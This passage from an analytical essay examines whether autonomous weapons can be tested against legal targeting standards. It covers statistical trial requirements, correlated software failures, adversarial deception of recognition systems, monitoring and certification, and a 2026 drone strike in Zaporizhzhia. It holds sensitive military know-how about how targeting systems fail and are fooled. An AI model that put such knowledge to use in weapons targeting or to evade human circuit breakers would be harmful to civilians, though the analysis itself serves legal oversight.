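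If an autonomous drone faced this decision in a test, the tester could not fail it for either striking at noon or waiting, because one of the two reasonable commanders made each choice. The reasonable commander standard allows a range of decisions, so the tester could fail the drone only for a decision outside that range, such as bombing at noon to kill a single clerk.

A drone could pass every test by always making the most permissive decision that a reasonable commander could make. Some human commanders would strike where others would wait, but ten thousand copies of this drone would all strike, and many more civilians would die even though no single attack was clearly unlawful. The army can avoid this by setting a policy in advance on how permissive the drone should be within the range of reasonable decisions. It would then test the drone against the army's instructions as well as against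 a reasonable commander.

### Does the law bind weapons at all?

Wood's main argument, if it is right, would undermine the whole comparison. Wood argues that the rule of distinction regulates attacks, and that only people attack. On this view, a machine executes a process that somebody started, so it cannot obey or break the law any more than an artillery shell can.

Wood gives the attacker of the headquarters a choice between a guided bomb and a small armed drone. The bomb would kill everyone in the building. The attacker knows that the drone would kill all the soldiers and probably between three and five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Choosing the drone does not breach distinction if the expected deaths are proportionate. One might object that the drone picks out those civilians and shoots them, while the bomb kills them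 only because they are near a military target. Wood replies that the attacker is directing both weapons at the command centre, and that the bomb cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers at all.

Wood is right that the person who launches the drone bears the legal duty. But Wood's argument depends on this person knowing roughly how many civilians the drone will shoot by mistake, and somebody has to find that out before the launch. Corn's demand for performance and confidence can still serve as a rule about what officials must know before they hand the weapon over. Wood also compares people and machines when the comparison is useful. Wood writes that a weapon that attacks soldiers would have to recognise enemy uniforms, or at least do so about as well as a human combatant in a similar situation.

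A harder problem for Corn is that his test, which is meant to protect civilians, would lead to more civilian deaths if the air force used the bomb instead of the drone. A well-trained soldier would seldom shoot a cleaner for holding a mop, so the drone would fail the test. The bomb would then kill between five and ten civilians in the building, while the drone would have killed between three and five.

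Corn's best answer is that officials approve a weapon for many attacks, not just this one. Once the drone is in service, a commander may use it where soldiers could have gone, and it would be worse than the soldiers it replaced. Officials could use its task and purpose to limit it to targets that the air force would otherwise bomb. That would save the cleaners, but it means comparing the drone with the bomb. Corn should probably accept this, because the sensible comparison is with whatever the military would use without the weapon, and that will often not be a soldier.

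### How good is the human?

Another objection is that soldiers are poor models. Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), accuses opponents of these weapons of comparing them with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and never panics. Heller cites experiments in which:

- students holding a gun were more likely than students holding a ball to think that other people were holding guns;
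- American military cadets more often mistook tools for guns after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing;
- operators of the Patriot air defence system made different errors about the same aircraft depending on the order in which they received the same information.

The study most awkward for Corn asked naval air defence officers to judge the threat from approaching aircraft in six realistic 18-minute scenarios. The officers neglected how common each kind of aircraft was and favoured evidence that fitted their conclusions. Experience and training made almost no difference to these biases. If that holds more widely, "the best-trained soldier" may be hardly better than any other soldier at some of the judgments that matter most.

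It may not hold more widely. The naval study dates from 1993 and concerned one kind of task, and a student identifying pictures in a laboratory is very different from a platoon that has trained together for a year. Heller's evidence for the machines is also thin. It includes a system that sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with about 95 per cent accuracy, but consumer goods, unlike many military targets, are not usually camouflaged.

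Even so, the objection weakens the case against autonomous weapons more than it weakens Corn's argument, since Corn never claims that soldiers are reliable. Heller also uses human soldiers as the standard. Instead of human control during combat, Heller favours "meaningful human certification", in which people establish beforehand that the weapon can carry out a mission at least as well as soldiers can. People who programme and launch a weapon have time to think, so Heller expects them to make fewer of these errors than people in a firefight. That supports Corn's decision to put the main check before fielding.

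The main danger of a human standard is that it could be too low, so human performance works better as a minimum than as a target. If tired and frightened soldiers misidentify one person in fifty, a weapon that does the same is no improvement, and engineers may have been able to build a better one cheaply. Heller points out that the duty to spare civilians could oblige a state to use autonomous weapons if they would reduce civilian casualties. By the same reasoning, a state choosing between two such weapons should not settle for the worse one merely because it is as good as a soldier.

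### One flaw in every copy

The same average error rate can also carry very different risks. Suppose an army sends out a thousand soldiers a day, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking the wrong target. If their mistakes are independent, the army can expect about one wrong attack a day, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is less than one in a million.

Suppose it sends out a thousand identical drones instead. They make no mistakes on 999 days out of a thousand. On the other day it snows, the software mistakes snow-covered ambulances for missile launchers, and every drone attacks one. The average is still one wrong attack a day, but all thousand happen on the same day.

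Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (2015) also warns that an autonomous weapon might work perfectly 99.99 per cent of the time and fail very badly otherwise. In 2003 the Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed their crews, but its operators were beside it and could switch it off. Operators may be unable to switch off a drone that has lost its radio link. An enemy could also look for the flaw, and if it found a way to fool one drone, it could use it against all of them.

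Soldiers' mistakes are not really independent either, because soldiers share training, orders, rumours and prejudices. Corn attributes most violations to a unit's climate, orders and discipline. A frightened battalion that has just lost men to a car bomb may shoot at many cars. Identical software is easier to correct, because engineers who find a flaw can fix every copy, while officers have to retrain soldiers a few at a time. But soldiers have different backgrounds, so one of them may notice that a car is full of children. If one drone misses the children because of a software flaw, the drone beside it will probably miss them too.

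Defense One proposes human "circuit breakers", modelled on the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge, to stop a weapon that starts to fail. An army could also launch fewer drones at a time, or use several kinds with different software. These measures would not change the average error rate, so their benefit would not show up in a comparison with soldiers' average. Corn's standard also needs a limit on how many wrong attacks a single flaw can cause before somebody stops the weapon. A flaw might cause one or two wrong attacks by a single drone under constant watch, but a thousand drones out of radio contact could continue until they ran out of ammunition.

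## Whether testing can show that a weapon meets the standard

Corn's rule keeps an autonomous weapon out of service unless officials can validate its compliance, but his chapter does not say how they could do so. The rule amounts to the ban that Corn opposes if nobody can devise a convincing test, and it would keep few weapons out of service if officials accepted a weak one. Corn does expect a state's standards to define the "degree of accuracy" a weapon needs, which would at least give testers a figure to use.

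### What a tester can score

Distinction is the easiest rule to test, because the tester can know the right answer. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, split a decision about a parked civilian truck into four tasks. The attacker, human or machine, has to recognise that the object is a vehicle, not a gun emplacement; a truck, not a tank; civilian, not military; and loaded with building supplies, not ammunition. A tester who loaded the truck knows all four answers and can see which task the weapon gets wrong.

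In their other example, women and girls in Afghanistan were cutting grass with sickles in an area where Americans had come under attack. American soldiers mistook the sickles for guns, and mistook the women for men because the women were using their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one and injured four, all aged between six and seventeen. A tester could restage the scene with actors and an unarmed drone, but few people planning a test would have thought to include women carrying grass in their headscarves.

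Testers can score only part of a proportionality assessment. A weapon first has to estimate how many civilians an attack would kill, and a tester who has put twelve dummies in a building can check whether it counted them. The weapon then has to judge whether that many deaths would be excessive. Testers have no agreed answer to compare that judgment with, since reasonable commanders can disagree about the same attack.

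An expert panel could supply some of the missing answers. Suppose twenty experienced commanders and military lawyers separately judge the same written case. If nineteen call the attack excessive, a weapon that attacks has made an error. If they split eleven to nine, the weapon passes whether or not it attacks. A panel would catch only gross errors, and its answers would depend on who sat on it, so an army that appointed only its own officers might get lenient answers. Written cases also give the weapon facts that it would have to determine on its own in battle.

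Using a panel to set national standards would fit Corn's scheme, but Corn concedes that software capable of such sophisticated judgment "may well be impossible". Armies will probably prevent more disproportionate attacks by keeping the weapons they are likely to buy soon away from civilians than by any test.

### The missing human figure

A tester who wants to compare a weapon with a soldier also needs to know how often soldiers make mistakes. According to Trabucco and Heller, nobody has systematically compared machines with soldiers. For each rule of targeting, they want researchers to list the mental tasks it requires, measure how well machines and soldiers perform them now, and estimate how far each could improve. The researchers would then identify the situations in which one does better. Trabucco and Heller sketch this analysis only for the rule of distinction.

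The figures it cites are alarming, but they are not error rates. Misidentification by humans caused nearly half of the civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire accounted for 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles destroyed. To calculate an error rate, researchers would also need to know how often soldiers looked at a farmer or a friendly tank and correctly held their fire, and armies rarely record that. The Gulf War proportion was so high partly because the enemy destroyed so few American vehicles.

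An army could instead put soldiers through the same staged scenes as the weapon. But Trabucco and Heller list noise, heat, lack of sleep and the threat of harm among the causes of soldiers' mistakes, and an exercise cannot safely reproduce that threat. Soldiers might do better in an exercise than in battle because they are calm, or worse because they know nobody will die. Until somebody does this research, nobody can put a number on the standard "as good as a trained soldier".

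### How many trials

Suppose an army wants a weapon to choose the wrong target in fewer than 1 per cent of engagements. If the true error rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of completing *n* independent trials without an error would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at 299 trials. The army would therefore need 299 trials without an error to show with 95 per cent confidence that the weapon meets the limit.

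| What the army wants to show | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Error rate below 1%, with no errors in the test | 299 |
| Error rate below 1%, with one error in the test | 473 |
| Error rate below 0.1%, with no errors in the test | 2,995 |
| That a weapon's 1% error rate differs from soldiers' 2% | About 2,300 by the weapon and 2,300 by soldiers |

The first three rows use 95 per cent confidence. The last row uses a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

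A weapon that meets the standard can also fail a short test. One that errs once in 200 engagements, half the permitted rate, has only about a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without an error. A small comparison that finds no difference between the weapon and soldiers proves little, because it may have too few trials to detect one. Corn puts the burden of proof on those who want the weapon, so officials should treat an inconclusive result as a failure.

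An army could easily afford 299 trials, but making them independent is harder. If a drone flies past the same truck in the same field 299 times, its software will probably produce much the same result each time, so the testers need different trucks, backgrounds, angles and light.

They also need enough trials in each setting. Day or night, dry weather, rain or snow, and open country or town make twelve combinations. The army would need 3,588 error-free trials to have the same assurance about each. If it spread 299 trials across all twelve, each would get about 25. Twenty-five trials without an error in a snowy town at night would rule out only error rates above about 11 per cent.

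Test results also depend on the mix of vehicles. Suppose the software misclassifies one vehicle in twenty, whether military or civilian, and attacks everything it classifies as military. On a range where half the vehicles are military, 95 per cent of its attacks would hit lawful targets. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is military, it would attack about five civilian vehicles for every military one. The army therefore has to say whether its 1 per cent limit applies to vehicles seen or vehicles attacked, and test with a realistic mix of traffic.

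### Can experts debug it?

Corn's hope that experts could "debug" a weapon suits conventional software, where an engineer can often find and correct the faulty instruction. Modern image recognition, however, usually relies on a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training on examples. No single line of code defines a bread van. If the network mistakes bread vans for ammunition trucks, engineers can train it on more pictures of bread vans, but this may also change how it classifies ambulances.

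Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe opacity and brittleness as two obstacles to testing autonomous weapons. Opacity means that auditors may not be able to tell why a model chose a target. Brittleness means that performance falls rapidly in conditions outside the training data, even when a person would consider the change irrelevant. In their example, a weapon trained on many kinds of landscape but tested only in temperate parts of Europe may perform poorly in the tropics.

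Repeated testing can make this worse. Each time engineers correct a failure on the European range, they may fit the weapon more closely to that range, raising its score there but worsening its performance elsewhere. Testers could reduce the problem by hiding some scenes from the engineers until the final test. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also find that current certification procedures, designed for conventional weapons, offer little guidance on how to measure AI. Their paper is a position paper, so it is better evidence of how these weapons could fail than of how often they do.

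Corn was still partly right that software is easier to examine than a soldier. Testers can run thousands of copies of the software, replay the exact image that caused a mistake, and check whether a correction has broken anything that worked before, none of which is possible with a soldier. But these methods only show how the software behaves in cases testers have tried, which is much less than Corn hoped to learn from debugging.

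### Tires on tanks

Enemies will look for cases that nobody has tested. At a symposium in May 2025, lawyers and technical experts discussed an enemy that puts tires on its tanks so that an autonomous weapon's sensors no longer recognise the tanks. Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, both US Army officers, examine this scenario in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* (2025).

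A weapon that fails to recognise a tank covered in tires spares a lawful target. Retraining its software to recognise such tanks may be more dangerous for civilians, because the weapon might then also attack a tractor with tires piled on its trailer. McKee and Colclough write that armies may need to make such updates within hours.

Under US Army rules, if soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects, the original legal opinion is no longer valid and a central office of Army lawyers must review the weapon again. The officers want the Army to decide when retraining on new enemy tactics requires a fresh review. They argue that the central office cannot keep up with innovation at the front, and suggest three changes:

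- Legal advisers in combat units could carry out preliminary reviews.
- Headquarters in the theatre of war could review modifications to a system that the central office had already approved.
- A faster central board could set priorities, with AI helping to screen the cases.

These changes would speed up the legal opinion but not produce the evidence for it. If each trial takes ten minutes, 299 trials take about 50 hours. The results for the old software may not hold for the new version, either. Simulations are faster but contain only the tricks their programmers know about. A reasonable compromise would be to run the new version overnight on recordings of everything the old version classified correctly, then use it at first only where there are no civilians.

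Repeat reviews fit Corn's scheme if each substantial update counts as a new weapon to validate. Corn warned that development could outpace validation, and he states no exception for urgent need. An army that cannot check an update in time would have to keep using the old version, even if it no longer recognises the enemy's tanks, and few commanders would accept that for long.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

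On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Kramer (2026) reported for The New York Times that the drone hit a wall while trying to reach the station. Operators had sent it towards the station, and the software meant to choose the final target had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

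The evidence that the drone was autonomous is fairly strong, but it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), they found no antenna for communicating with an operator, but they did find an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer containing images of the terrain and code that showed what kinds of target the system would attack. Times reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Other coverage, such as Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), relies on the same investigation.

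If this account is right, a test of target recognition would not have revealed the fault that killed them. The drone could have identified propane tanks correctly in all 299 trials and still flown into the wall. Test flights among buildings might have shown how often it crashed, if the testers counted an explosion in the wrong place as a failure. They could also have put dummies beside the tanks to see whether the drone turned away. Its ability to turn away mattered all the more because, without a radio link, nobody could call it back.

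A lawyer could have found a more basic problem without any test. A propane tank at a gas station is normally a civilian object unless it contributes to military action, and recognising the tank does not show that it does. The reports mention no military use of this station, so even if the drone had flown perfectly, it might have carried out an unlawful attack. Corn's "task and purpose" statement is meant to expose this sort of problem before testing begins.

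Ukraine said that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in the city of Zaporizhzhia since May. In Russian-annexed Crimea, Ukraine has also been testing systems that select their own targets, and Meduza knew of no deaths from those tests by late August. Combat provides weather, jamming and enemy tricks that a test range cannot fully reproduce. But using an unproven weapon in a city to find out whether it works violates Corn's requirement that testing come before use.

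### Narrower uses, monitoring and certification

Restricting a weapon's use does the most to make testing manageable. Trabucco and Heller endorse a proposal to let weapons choose targets on their own only from categories that are "without question, targetable". Their claim that this would "essentially guarantee" compliance with distinction goes too far, because a weapon restricted to tanks can still mistake a tractor for one. But the restriction leaves fewer things for the weapon to confuse and fewer settings to test. A weapon confined to tanks in open desert, by day and in dry weather, needs only one of the twelve sets of trials.

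Corn writes that how much lethal capability a state fields in autonomous form must depend on how confident it is that the weapon will comply with the law. An army could apply this in stages, starting with empty desert and permitting use nearer to villages only after more tests.

Monitoring would supply some of the evidence for each stage. If a drone attacks a burnt-out truck in an empty desert, it harms nobody, but the army can still count the error. Monitoring could also reveal a gradual decline in performance, which operators may not notice, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn. Monitoring is difficult when a drone destroys itself and has no transmitter, since another aircraft would have to film the attack. For Corn's purposes, monitoring can add to testing before fielding but cannot replace it, because each error recorded near civilians may mean a death.

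M. L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, also proposes the "meaningful human certification" that Heller favours, in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Cummings divides it into two parts. A senior decision-maker would certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions, and the weapon's makers and buyers would certify that it can find and attack such a target with better odds than a human. Cummings thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. The remaining errors are mostly human ones, like the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, when planners chose the wrong coordinates and an accurate bomb killed three journalists.

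For moving or unexpected targets, Cummings would require proof that the weapon is "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances". That is stricter than Corn's demand that the weapon do at least as well as the best-trained soldier should. The two proposals are otherwise compatible, since both put the main check before fielding and the burden of proof on the weapon's supporters. If the check fails, Corn would prosecute the official who approved the weapon, while Cummings would end American arms manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents. A state could do both, and the manufacturer probably knows more about the software than the official does.

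Certification still has to be supported by testing. Cummings conceded in 2019 that engineers did not know how to predict when a vision system would misidentify something, and showed one that failed on a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire truck in unusual positions. Image recognition has improved, but in 2025 Simmons-Edler and colleagues still described brittleness as a well-documented problem. On present evidence, an official could honestly certify a weapon for fixed targets or for a narrow class of vehicles away from civilians. For a weapon that targets people in a city, the official would have no reliable human error rate to compare it with and no set of correct answers for testing its proportionality judgments, so Corn's rule would keep it out of service.
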